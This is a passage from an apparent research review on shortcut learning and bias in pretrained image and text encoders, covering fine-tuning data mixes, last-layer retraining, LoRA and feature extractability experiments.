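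The encoder trained at $p = 0$ was less sensitive to JPEG settings than the encoder trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original ImageNet contains some correlation. However, at $p = 0$ they recompressed every image with a randomly chosen setting. This removes any natural correlation, but it also trains the network to recognise objects under varied compression, much like the blurring and colour changes that reduced sensitivity in their other experiments. Either change could have lowered the sensitivity, so this comparison alone does not confirm the correlation.

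Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. These settings could not correlate with the classes, yet the network's JPEG distraction score was 2.0 points and its resizing score 6.1, comparable to those of a network trained on real photographs. They suggest that the generator had learned to reproduce the processing traces in its own training data, including their link to the content. The result could also mean that a network stays sensitive to any fine detail that its training never taught it to ignore, in which case some of the natural sensitivity would not be a learned shortcut.

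Reducing this sensitivity coincided with better performance on unusual images. With the extra image changes during training, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted photographs, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renderings and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Those changes include conversion to grey, which may help with sketches directly, so the gains don't measure how much harm the compression traces had done. Stojnić and colleagues leave open how strongly the traces affect downstream tasks for encoders already in use.

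Instead of planting a feature, researchers can trace downstream errors back to examples in an existing pretraining dataset. Jain's (2024) thesis, *A Data-Based Perspective on Model Reliability*, describes a method for estimating how a single pretraining example changes a downstream prediction. Jain used the method to find and remove harmful pretraining examples, which improved performance after transfer. Combined with a test such as the pasted tennis ball, it could help identify which photographs in a natural dataset are responsible for a particular shortcut.

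## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data

Someone who downloads an encoder can rarely change its pretraining data but can choose the photographs used to fine-tune it. Wang and Russakovsky first checked how often a biased encoder leads to a more biased classifier after full fine-tuning. They then varied the mix of men and women in the fine-tuning data to see whether the bias would shrink.

### Four attributes out of eleven

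Wang and Russakovsky used the four ResNet-50 encoders described earlier, which were trained on CelebA. One was trained to classify gender, and the other three were controls trained on other facial attributes. They fine-tuned each encoder on 1,024 faces for each of 11 other attributes, choosing the learning rate and weight decay by validation loss, and compared the gaps in false positive rate between women and men.

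For four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), the classifier built on the gender encoder was more biased than the one built on the worst of three controls. Comparing it with the worst control is a strict test, because the largest of three noisy gaps will usually exceed a typical control's gap. But an encoder trained only to tell men from women is an extreme case, and most downloaded encoders probably have weaker links to gender, so four out of eleven is not an estimate of how often released encoders pass on a bias.

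### Correlation level, salience and sample size

To explain why some attributes were affected and others weren't, Wang and Russakovsky looked at three factors. The first is the correlation level, which is the share of women among the faces with the attribute (80% if four out of five people wearing earrings are women). The second is salience, or how easily a network learns gender compared with the attribute. To measure it, they trained networks on faces where gender and the attribute always coincided, then tested them on faces where the two didn't coincide to see which one the networks had learned.

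They ran a regression on 22 observations, in which each attribute appeared once at its natural correlation level and once at 80%. Correlation level had an estimated effect of 2.19 on bias from the gender encoder (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85), and salience had an estimated effect of 1.30 (0.27 to 2.34). The gender encoder therefore produced more bias when gender was a better cue in the fine-tuning data and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute.

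The two effects are on different scales, so the larger number doesn't mean that correlation matters more. The evidence for correlation is somewhat stronger, though, because the researchers set the correlation level themselves. They could only observe salience, and attributes that are hard to see may differ from the rest in other ways. Both effects fit the theory. If gender correlates with an attribute in the fine-tuning data, the network can reduce its errors by keeping its existing response to gender, and it has more errors to reduce this way when the attribute is hard to learn.

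The third factor is the number of fine-tuning examples, which they varied from 16 to about 130,000. For earrings, the gender encoder and a control gave similar gaps from around 512 faces. For eyebags, which were less salient and more strongly correlated with gender, this took around 4,096. (Earrings were also one of the four attributes that showed inheritance at 1,024 faces, so that case must be borderline.)

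Equal gaps mean that inheritance has disappeared, but both classifiers may still rely on gender because of the correlation in the fine-tuning data.

Adding data doesn't always reduce inheritance either. The researchers selected COCO photographs in which the objects strongly predicted the person's gender, and fine-tuned a gender encoder and a control on them. The difference in bias between the two encoders was larger with 10,000 images than with 1,000. The researchers suspect the correlation was so strong that continuing to learn it helped the network. This resembles the reinforcement that the theory predicts when the spurious feature is still useful downstream.

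Training from scratch avoids inheriting shortcuts from a pretrained encoder. In the CelebA experiments, it gave smaller gender gaps until the fine-tuning set became large, but it was much less accurate on small sets. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch across seven datasets. Pretraining generally improved performance, but neither approach consistently gave smaller gaps between groups.

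### Changing the mix of men and women

For the correction experiments, Wang and Russakovsky switched to encoders that people use in practice. MoCo and SimCLR learned from unlabelled images, Places learned to recognise scenes, and a fourth encoder came from the TorchVision library. They also tested a network trained from scratch. They fixed the correlation level in the test set at 20% or 80% and varied it in the fine-tuning set from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

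Women made up 20% of the test faces with eyebags. The table shows what happened when women's share in the fine-tuning set rose, along with results for recognising chairs in COCO. A negative gap means more false positives among men.

| Task and encoder | How the mix changed | Women's share of positives | AUC | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebags, MoCo | Unchanged | 20% | 0.88 | −46 |
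| | Different faces | 30% | 0.88 | −27 |
| | Different faces | 40% | 0.85 | −5 |
| Eyebags, MoCo | Unchanged (reweighting run) | 20% | 0.892 | −45 |
| | Same faces, reweighted | 30% | 0.886 | −34 |
| | Same faces, reweighted | 40% | 0.86 | −17 |
| Chair, MoCo | Unchanged | 20% | 0.81 | −1.5 |
| Chair, Places | Unchanged | 20% | 0.84 | −2.4 |
| | Different photographs | 40% | 0.84 | −0.2 |

Raising the proportion from 20% to 30% cut the eyebags gap by about two fifths with no visible loss of accuracy. Reweighting the existing faces helped less, perhaps because it adds no new examples of women with eyebags. With only 128 faces, reducing the gap required a larger change in the mix.

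The drop in AUC from 0.88 to 0.85 may slightly overstate how much the correction harms the classifier. Most people with eyebags in the test set are men, so a classifier gains accuracy there by using gender, and some of the drop may come from losing that advantage.

The COCO results are less clear. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on 5,000 photographs to recognise chairs or dining tables, and the gap did not shrink steadily as the mix changed. They report that some mix always reduced the gap while keeping the accuracy of a more biased model. With eleven mixes to choose from and gaps of about two points, one could look good partly by chance. Someone applying the method would also have to choose the mix before seeing the test results.

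A more important limitation is that the correction experiments have no matched control encoder, so they show that the total gap fell but not whether the inherited part did. Suppose a control had given an eyebags gap of 40 points at a 20% share and 21 points at 30%. The inherited part would be 6 points in both cases, and the whole improvement would have come from weakening the correlation in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning both the gender encoder and a control on every mix would separate the two effects, much as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* swaps fine-tuning datasets between two language models. For someone who only needs a less biased classifier, the fall in the total gap matters more than its source.

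Wang and Russakovsky found a similar pattern when they compared encoders pretrained on different subtypes of a category, such as blond and brown hair within "light hair". When the fine-tuning set had 128 images, with half the positive examples from each subtype, AUC on a subtype was 0.124 lower if the encoder had not seen it in pretraining. In a separate set where the neglected subtype was 10% of the positives, raising its share to 30% compensated for the weaker encoder in 6 of 12 cases with 128 images and 8 of 12 with 1,024.

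### Frozen layers or missing features

Wang and Russakovsky are more optimistic about correcting biases through the fine-tuning data than Salman and colleagues, who found that biases can persist even when those data don't contain them. Wang and Russakovsky think the difference probably arose because Salman and colleagues froze layers. Freezing would explain why adding yellow squares at random to the fine-tuning images corrected the classifier only after full fine-tuning.

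But freezing layers can't explain why Salman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned classifiers still responded to squares, people and chain patterns. Those features were missing from the fine-tuning data, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's fine-tuning sets always included both men and women. The presence of the feature in the fine-tuning data therefore explains more of the disagreement than layer freezing does.

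One result from Salman and colleagues doesn't fit this account. Their age classifier stayed sensitive to gender even after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's encoders had converged by about 4,096 faces, even for eyebags.

The choice of attributes may be the reason. Wang and Russakovsky kept only attributes that look the same on men and women. They excluded "young", for example, which is the attribute Salman and colleagues used. Its overlap with gender may make the bias harder to correct. Salman and colleagues also stopped at a balanced dataset, whereas Wang and Russakovsky recommend sometimes going beyond matching the test distribution to offset a bias. Adding extra young men and old women might have reduced the remaining sensitivity, but neither study tried this.

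The networks differed too. Wang and Russakovsky used only ResNet-50 and cited Salman and colleagues as evidence that results are similar across architectures. But Salman and colleagues used ResNet-18 in their main experiments, and it seemed less robust after full fine-tuning than the other architectures they tried. This may account for some of the disagreement.

A missing feature isn't always a problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to recognise blond hair using only photographs of women. They paired each photograph with a copy edited to change only the hair colour, so age, hairstyle and all other attributes were equally common in both classes. Fine-tuning on just 64 images gave high accuracy, and worst-group accuracy was better than expected of a model trained from scratch with the same average accuracy. Fine-tuning the same encoder on all of CelebA gave very little improvement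 over that baseline. Editing photographs also worked better than balancing the number of examples in each group.

Fine-tuning only on women did not correct Salman and colleagues' age classifier. The results probably differ because their encoder had learned to associate men with age, while CLIP seems to have represented hair colour in a way that carried over well from women to men. Leaving a group out of a small fine-tuning set is therefore safe only if the encoder already handles that group well, which is impossible to tell from the fine-tuning data.

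### Updating only part of the network

Recent work on medical images shows how much the effect of fine-tuning depends on the dataset. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, used RETFound, an encoder pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, to detect glaucoma. He compared a linear probe on the frozen encoder with a version in which he trained the last 4 of the encoder's 24 blocks. To measure the link with age, he correlated the glaucoma scores with the patients' ages, using only eyes without glaucoma.

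In PAPILA, a dataset of 420 eyes where the healthy patients are younger than those with glaucoma, this correlation rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50 after fine-tuning. AUC hardly changed, at 0.83 to 0.84, so ordinary testing would have missed the change. In ODIR-5K, with 6,713 eyes and a weaker link between age and glaucoma, the correlation rose from 0.11 to about 0.15, and AUC improved from 0.83 to 0.91. The advantage from age differences between patients more than doubled in PAPILA but stayed the same in ODIR-5K.

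This fits Wang and Russakovsky's finding that small, strongly correlated datasets are the most troublesome. But the two datasets Sharma compared differ in both size and correlation, so we can't tell which matters more. Without a control encoder, we also can't tell how much of the reliance on age came from RETFound's pretraining.

Balancing the fine-tuning data may not be enough to make medical image classifiers fair. In *SWiFT* (2025), full fine-tuning on balanced data made classifiers fairer on some datasets but less fair than the starting model on others. Adding a bias penalty to the loss worked more consistently. Balancing removes the correlation between the label and a recorded group, but a model can still overfit a small balanced set.

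How much of the network researchers retrain also matters. In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations in the reuse*, Mohamud and Brink (2025) trained a network to read the left digit in side-by-side pictures of two digits, then adapted it to read the right one. Even when the two digits were unrelated, a new head on the frozen network appeared to rely heavily on the left digit. They inferred this from estimates of each pixel's contribution to the output, which is less direct than swapping the left digit and checking whether the answer changes. Retraining more layers improved accuracy, especially when the digits were weakly correlated.

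Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now a common way to adapt large encoders, keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. One would therefore expect it to preserve more of an encoder's quirks than full fine-tuning does, and two studies of attacks support this. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), small image changes designed to fool the original encoder still worked after LoRA but were much less effective after full fine-tuning. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), full fine-tuning on clean text tended to erase the link between a trigger planted in a language model and its label, while methods that train few weights tended to keep it.

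Attackers choose triggers and image changes that work, so natural shortcuts may behave differently. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on image and language tasks and found no consistent difference in fairness between groups. In *FiLoRA* (2026), removing the spurious cues substantially changed predictions after either method. Neither comparison includes a control encoder without the spurious association, so LoRA could still pass on more of a pretrained shortcut than full fine-tuning does, even where the final classifiers look equally biased.

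## Experiments that retrain the last layer to separate the encoder's share from the head's

When a fine-tuned classifier mistakes cats on grass for dogs, the fault may lie in the encoder or the head. The encoder may represent the muzzle too poorly for any head to use, or the head may give grass too much weight even though the representation contains all the information it needs. Researchers can't distinguish these causes by changing the fine-tuning data, because full fine-tuning trains both parts together. Instead, they retrain only the last layer by freezing the encoder, discarding the original head and fitting new ones.

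Researchers compare two linear heads on the same encoder. They fit one to data in which most dogs stand on grass, and the other to group-balanced data, in which every combination of animal and background is equally common. Suppose worst-group accuracy is 50% with the first head and 85% with the second. The first head's extra 35 points of error are avoidable without changing the encoder, since the second head uses the same representation. The encoder accounts for at most the remaining 15 points, some of which may come from wrong labels, hard photographs or too few examples for fitting the head.

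If the encoder was fine-tuned, the new head must also be trained on images the encoder was not trained on. Sagawa and colleagues' networks had fitted even the minority training images, so the representation separated those images by class whether or not it would separate new ones. Fitting a new head to those images therefore gives little information about which features generalise.

### Balanced heads on the standard benchmarks

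Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 and BERT in the ordinary way and then replaced the head with the average of ten logistic regressions, each fitted to a different group-balanced subset of the validation data. Besides the three benchmarks described earlier, they used CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

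| Benchmark | Worst group, original head | Worst group, balanced head | Average, original head | Average, balanced head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

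In a second test, Kirichenko and colleagues left the head unchanged and removed the shortcut from the test images by showing the birds against plain grey. They had trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of correlation between bird type and background. The network trained at 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. Without any minority examples in training, the scores were 38.4% and 94.0%. On grey, the biased networks therefore recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced backgrounds, which scored 94.7%.

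These networks started from ImageNet weights, which already represent birds, so the grey-background test shows only that fine-tuning preserved the core feature. To test whether a network can learn a core feature from biased data, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a balanced head could classify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, the original networks got 0% accuracy in the worst group. A balanced head still did well if the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but not if it showed cars and trucks. An encoder can therefore miss a core feature, but in these tests it did so only when the feature was hard to learn and the shortcut always matched the label.

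*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used balanced heads to examine group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to reduce the loss of its worst group. Group DRO reached 90.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. With balanced heads on both encoders, the scores were 90.0% and 91.1%. Group DRO had evidently improved the head, while its encoder's core features were about as good as those from ordinary training. Across all the paper's datasets, no such robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the heads were retrained.

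Varying weight decay gave a similar result on CelebA. Training without weight decay produced the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was retrained, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards.

Chest X-rays were an exception. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature was a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Balanced heads often failed to improve on the original ones, and Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original heads already weighted the features well.

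### New data or balanced data?

Kirichenko and colleagues trained their balanced head on data that, unlike the original head's, were balanced and new to the encoder. LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining on held-out data could help even when those data were as imbalanced as the training set. If so, part of the gap between the two heads would not be due to the spurious correlation.

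Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first tried to explain that result by neural collapse, in which the representations of all training images in a class shrink towards the class average during training. They measured it with

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of the representations around their own class averages, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse gives zero.

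They hypothesized that majority examples dominate each class average, so a head fitted to collapsed representations would be biased. The representations of held-out images do not collapse, so a new head fitted to them might move towards a max-margin classifier that treats the groups more equally.

The measurements did not support this. On all four benchmarks, $\mathcal{NC}_1$ fell during the first few epochs and then levelled off, without approaching zero even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on training and held-out images were within a factor of ten of each other. The new heads had still not converged to the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

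Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave large gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt performance when the held-out set was worse balanced. At the benchmarks' natural ratios, without any balancing, it never clearly helped. They attribute much of the earlier gain to a weak baseline, because the class-balancing method had damaged the original networks on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the earlier held-out set had better group balance than the training set.

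This supports attributing the gap between heads to the correlation in their training data. A head retrained at a given ratio also scored much like a whole network trained at that ratio. The correlation between the two scores averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. So on Waterbirds and CivilComments, the balance of the head's training data mattered far more than the balance of the encoder's.

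On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was highest when the retraining data contained more majority than minority examples, and it fell as the groups approached equal size. The accuracy of a head retrained on equal-sized groups can therefore understate how well the encoder represents the core feature.

### How much of the remaining error comes from the encoder

A balanced head also makes errors because it has seen few examples. Stromberg and colleagues derive the size of this effect for a simplified case in which each class forms a round Gaussian cloud at distance $s$ from the origin, on opposite sides. For two equally common classes and a head fitted with squared loss, the error approaches

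$$Q\!\left(\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{\delta + s^2}}\right), \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{numbers in the representation}}{\text{retraining examples}},$$

where $Q(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. With $s = 2$ and unlimited examples, the error is 2.3%. With five examples for each number in the representation it is 4.0%, and with two it is 9.1%. The encoder is the same in all three cases, so about three quarters of the last figure comes from the shortage of data.

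Discarding examples to balance the classes makes the shortage worse. If the rarer class makes up 5% of the data, cutting the larger class to the same size leaves a tenth of the examples and makes $\delta$ ten times as large. The formula holds only for $\delta$ below 1, but $\delta$ is above 1 for the Waterbirds heads because ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 numbers and the validation set has 1,199 images. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used a penalty that allows most of the head's weights to be zero.

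In other cases the encoder really is at fault. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, show that the outcome depends on how noisy the core and spurious features are. In their linear model, the label is the core feature plus noise of variance $\eta_c^2$. In the training data, the spurious feature is the label plus noise of variance $\eta_s^2$, and in the test data it is noise alone. Training gives the core feature the weight

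$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}$$

and the spurious feature the weight $1 - \alpha$.

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, $\alpha$ times the core feature plus $1 - \alpha$ times the spurious one, so a new head can only rescale it. Let the core feature have variance 1. If the core noise is 0.1 and the spurious noise is 0.9, then $\alpha = 0.9$, and the best rescaling leaves about 1% of the core feature's variance unexplained. If the two noise levels are swapped, then $\alpha = 0.1$ and 89% is left unexplained, because scaling the number up to recover the core feature also scales up the noise in the spurious one.

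For wider two-layer networks, Ye and colleagues prove that when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after retraining approaches a limit of at most $1 + \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the lowest possible error. When the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound on this error that exceeds the lowest possible error and typically grows as the spurious feature becomes less noisy. Both results assume unlimited training data.

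They found the same pattern in an ImageNet-pretrained network fine-tuned on images made of two halves. When the core half was noisier than the spurious half, a head retrained after fine-tuning did worse than one fitted to the original pretrained encoder, so fine-tuning had made the encoder worse.

Ignoring the few wrong labels, Ye and colleagues put the core noise in Waterbirds at 0% and the spurious noise at 5%. This case is favourable because the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. The reverse could be true of a medical dataset with uncertain diagnoses and a clear hospital mark on every scan, so high scores from balanced heads on Waterbirds are weak evidence about such data.

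Retraining the head also only partly corrects texture bias, the tendency of ImageNet classifiers to recognise objects by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues started with a standard ResNet-50 that followed shape in 21.4% of such images. Refitting its head on copies of ImageNet with the textures replaced raised this to 34.0%. A whole network trained on those copies reached 81.4%, so the new head achieved about a fifth of that increase.

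### Spurious encoding and core forgetting

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, train both the encoder and the head with and without the spurious correlation. Write $E(\text{encoder}, \text{head})$ for the error on clean test data, in which the spurious feature predicts nothing, with $c$ for a part trained on clean data and $s$ for a part trained on skewed data. The error that the skew adds splits up in two ways:

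$$E(s,s) - E(c,c) = \underbrace{E(s,s) - E(c,s)}_{\text{spurious encoding}} + \underbrace{E(c,s) - E(c,c)}_{\text{core underuse}}$$

$$E(s,s) - E(c,c) = \underbrace{E(s,c) - E(c,c)}_{\text{core forgetting}} + \underbrace{E(s,s) - E(s,c)}_{\text{spurious amplification}}$$

Spurious encoding compares the two encoders under heads trained on skewed data, so it measures how much the skewed encoder increases those heads' use of the shortcut. Core forgetting compares the encoders under heads trained on clean data and measures what the skewed encoder has lost. Last-layer retraining measures the gap called spurious amplification.

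For a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, with the background matching the bird in nearly all training images, their results imply these errors:

| Encoder | Head | Error on clean test data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2.1% |
| Clean | Skewed | 2.2% |
| Skewed | Clean | 7.4% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 18.2% |

No single percentage describes the head's share of the failure, because the harm comes from combining a skewed head with a skewed encoder. A clean head removes about 10.8 of the 16.1 points of added error, or two thirds, yet a skewed head on a clean encoder adds only 0.1 points. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested four architectures on each of three datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA and small photographs with a digit as a watermark). A clean head removed 67% to 88% of the added error in all twelve cases. A skewed head on a clean encoder caused less than 1% of the added error in nine cases and at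 most 17.5% in the other three.

The clean encoder probably gave so much protection because it had trained on the same birds as the skewed head, with only the backgrounds changed. Its representation would already have separated those birds by their own appearance. An encoder downloaded from elsewhere has not been trained on those birds, so anyone who fits a linear probe to biased data should not take reassurance from the 0.1 points.

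To find out where these effects arise, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks, with the head as the last. They trained two networks in parallel, one on clean batches and one on skewed versions of the same batches, and varied how many early blocks the two shared. This design gave every block the same number of updates, which would not be true if some blocks were retrained afterwards.

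They conclude that shallow layers do most of the encoding of spurious features and deep layers do most of the forgetting of core features. In a small vision transformer trained on watermarked photographs, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding, and the last two for about 92% of the forgetting. But on CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender, roughly 60% of the encoding came from the block just before the head in all four architectures. This makes sense if networks detect a watermarked digit early and recognise a person's gender only after combining many details.

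### Encoders that have never seen the benchmark

The encoders discussed so far had been fine-tuned on the biased data. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used Waterbirds to test three pretrained encoders without fine-tuning them. They trained one head on the biased training set and a balanced head on parts of the test set with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. They tested on the rest of the test set.

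They also tried two ways to remove the background from the representation. In the first, they estimated how strongly each entry depended on pixels of the bird and of the background, and kept only the entries that depended most on the bird. In the second, they trained a linear map that splits the representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. The table gives worst-group accuracy, using the best setting where several were reported.

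| Encoder | Biased head | Biased head, background entries removed | Biased head on the bird part | Balanced head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 67.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 88.6% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

Removing entries helped with the first two encoders, but not with DINOv2, whose entries mostly mix bird and background. Darbinyan and colleagues call such features entangled. Even in ResNet-50, background information was only partly concentrated in particular entries. A random rotation, which mixes the entries without losing information, canceled the benefit of removing entries.

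Entanglement of this kind, unlike a complete merging of the two features, does not stop a linear head from ignoring the background. A linear map followed by a linear head is itself a linear head on the original representation, so the scores in the fourth column were within reach of an ordinary probe. The biased head simply didn't find those weights, as one would expect from the preference for high-variance directions. (Darbinyan and colleagues needed to know each training image's background to find them.)

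Izmailov and colleagues used penalised heads averaged over several subsets and got 88.2% from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. That is over 5 points above the balanced score in the table, so the balanced scores are not quite the upper bounds that Darbinyan and colleagues call them. At least some of the remaining 17% error may come from how the head was fitted.

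Fine-tuning that ResNet-50 on the biased images raised the balanced head's score to 92.9%, so the encoder's core features improved despite the correlation. Fine-tuning the larger ConvNeXt Large changed the score only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Its pretraining data already included many Waterbirds species as classes, which left little to learn. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of what an encoder learns in fine-tuning.

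### The same encoder with a second task

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, then froze the encoders and fitted new heads. On an encoder with ordinary training, a biased head reached 40.0% accuracy in the worst group and a balanced head reached 83.3%. An encoder trained with group DRO scored 86.3% with its original head but only 40.7% with a new biased head. A classifier can therefore be robust even when its encoder gives no protection against a biased new head.

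Deng and colleagues warn that the biased and balanced heads differ in more than the balance of their training data. They fitted the biased heads to the encoder's own training images and the balanced heads to validation images, and they used different optimisers. Some of the 43-point gap may therefore come from the fitting procedure.

They also trained encoders with a penalty on the distance between the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. Adding this penalty to group DRO raised the biased head's score from 40.7% to 64.1%. The balanced head's score rose only from 81.3% to 84.4%, which is within the variation between runs. Two encoders can therefore score about the same with a balanced head but very differently with a biased one, so anyone who has only biased data for fitting a probe needs to know the biased head's score.

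For the second task, Deng and colleagues kept the hair-colour encoders frozen and trained heads to recognise smiling, using CelebA's ordinary training data. Worst-group accuracy was 74.2% with the ordinary encoder and 74.0% with the group DRO encoder, so group DRO's advantage did not carry over to this task either. The penalty raised these scores to 76.9% and 79.6%. But it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points for three of the four other training methods, although two of these drops are small compared with the variation between runs.

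Deng and colleagues' diagnostic probes suggest a reason. In the ordinary and group DRO encoders, which gained most on smiling, the penalty barely changed how well a probe could tell an open mouth from a closed one. In the other four, the probe's accuracy fell by 4.7 to 13.2 points, and only one gained on smiling, by 0.8 points. Making those four encoders represent men and women similarly had apparently removed information about mouths, which a smile detector needs. Since they fitted no balanced heads for smiling, the experiment can't show how much of the error on that task comes from the encoder and how much from the head.

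### The head's share

In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, a balanced head removed 72% of the worst group's errors on Waterbirds and 78% on CelebA, but only 26% on MultiNLI and 33% on CivilComments. With Darbinyan and colleagues' three frozen encoders, it removed between 53% and 64%. The head therefore accounts for more than half of the worst-group error in these image tasks and a smaller part in the text tasks. The reduction on MultiNLI may be smaller partly because a classifier sometimes needs the negation words, as Holstege and colleagues suggested.

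The image result is well established for ResNets and a few newer networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds or CelebA. For pretrained encoders that haven't been fine-tuned, the evidence comes mainly from Waterbirds, where the labels are clean and the pretraining data contain many birds. None of these experiments has a control encoder, so they can show that an error comes from the encoder but not whether the pretraining data caused it.

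## Experiments that set two text features against each other

Much of the evidence on frozen encoders comes from a single pair of features, birds and their backgrounds, which isn't enough to determine which kinds of feature classifiers tend to prefer. Testing many pairs is practical with text because researchers can generate passages with almost any combination of properties.

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to separate computer code from prose, but all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. The classifier could label every example correctly using either the language or whether the text is code, and nothing in the data favours either feature. To find out which one it learned, the researcher tests it on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. If it groups Spanish prose with the code, it learned the language. This design is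 harder on the classifier than ordinary training, because most real datasets contain at least a few examples of the missing combinations.

### Extractability and counter-evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that BERT, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, tends to classify "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were entailments. The puzzle is that fine-tuning led BERT to rely on overlap even though diagnostic probes could recover a better feature, who did what to whom, from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

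Their explanation is that the worse feature was easier to extract. They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the sentences. The sender splits the data into blocks, and a classifier trained on the blocks already sent predicts the labels in the next. A label costs few bits if the classifier gave it a high probability:

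$$\text{MDL} = \sum_i -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_i$ comes from a classifier trained only on earlier blocks.

In an invented example with 1,000 labeled sentences, the first 100 labels take one bit each to encode because there is no classifier yet. If the remaining 900 take 0.1 bits each for a spurious feature and 0.6 bits each for the core feature, the minimum description length (MDL) is 190 bits for the spurious feature and 640 bits for the core one. A classifier trained on all 1,000 sentences might detect both features almost perfectly, even though it needed more examples to learn the core one. Lovering and colleagues divide the spurious feature's MDL by the core feature's to get the relative extractability of the core feature, which is 0.30 here.

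The other factor is counter-evidence, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appears without the core feature. In a test on sequences of ten numbers, the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, which is about equally easy to detect, a small network reached zero error with 0.1% counterexamples. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to detect (relative extractability 0.001), the network failed even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

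To study pretrained language models, Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets that each paired a rule of grammar with a superficial cue. In one, grammatical sentences had verbs that agreed with their subjects and also began with particular words, such as "often". They recorded the smallest share of counterexamples the fine-tuned model needed to follow the grammar almost perfectly. The rank correlation between this share and how easily the grammatical feature could be extracted relative to the cue was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical feature was easier to extract than the cue, the models learned it without any counterexamples.

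However, Lovering and colleagues computed MDL by updating all the classifier's weights rather than training a probe on a frozen encoder, so their measure captures how quickly fine-tuning learns a feature on its own. This makes it less surprising that MDL predicts what fine-tuning learns when two features compete, and the result doesn't show that a frozen probe would predict it equally well. They also note that they did not establish cause, which would require changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning.

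### Thirty-seven features in 1,326 contests

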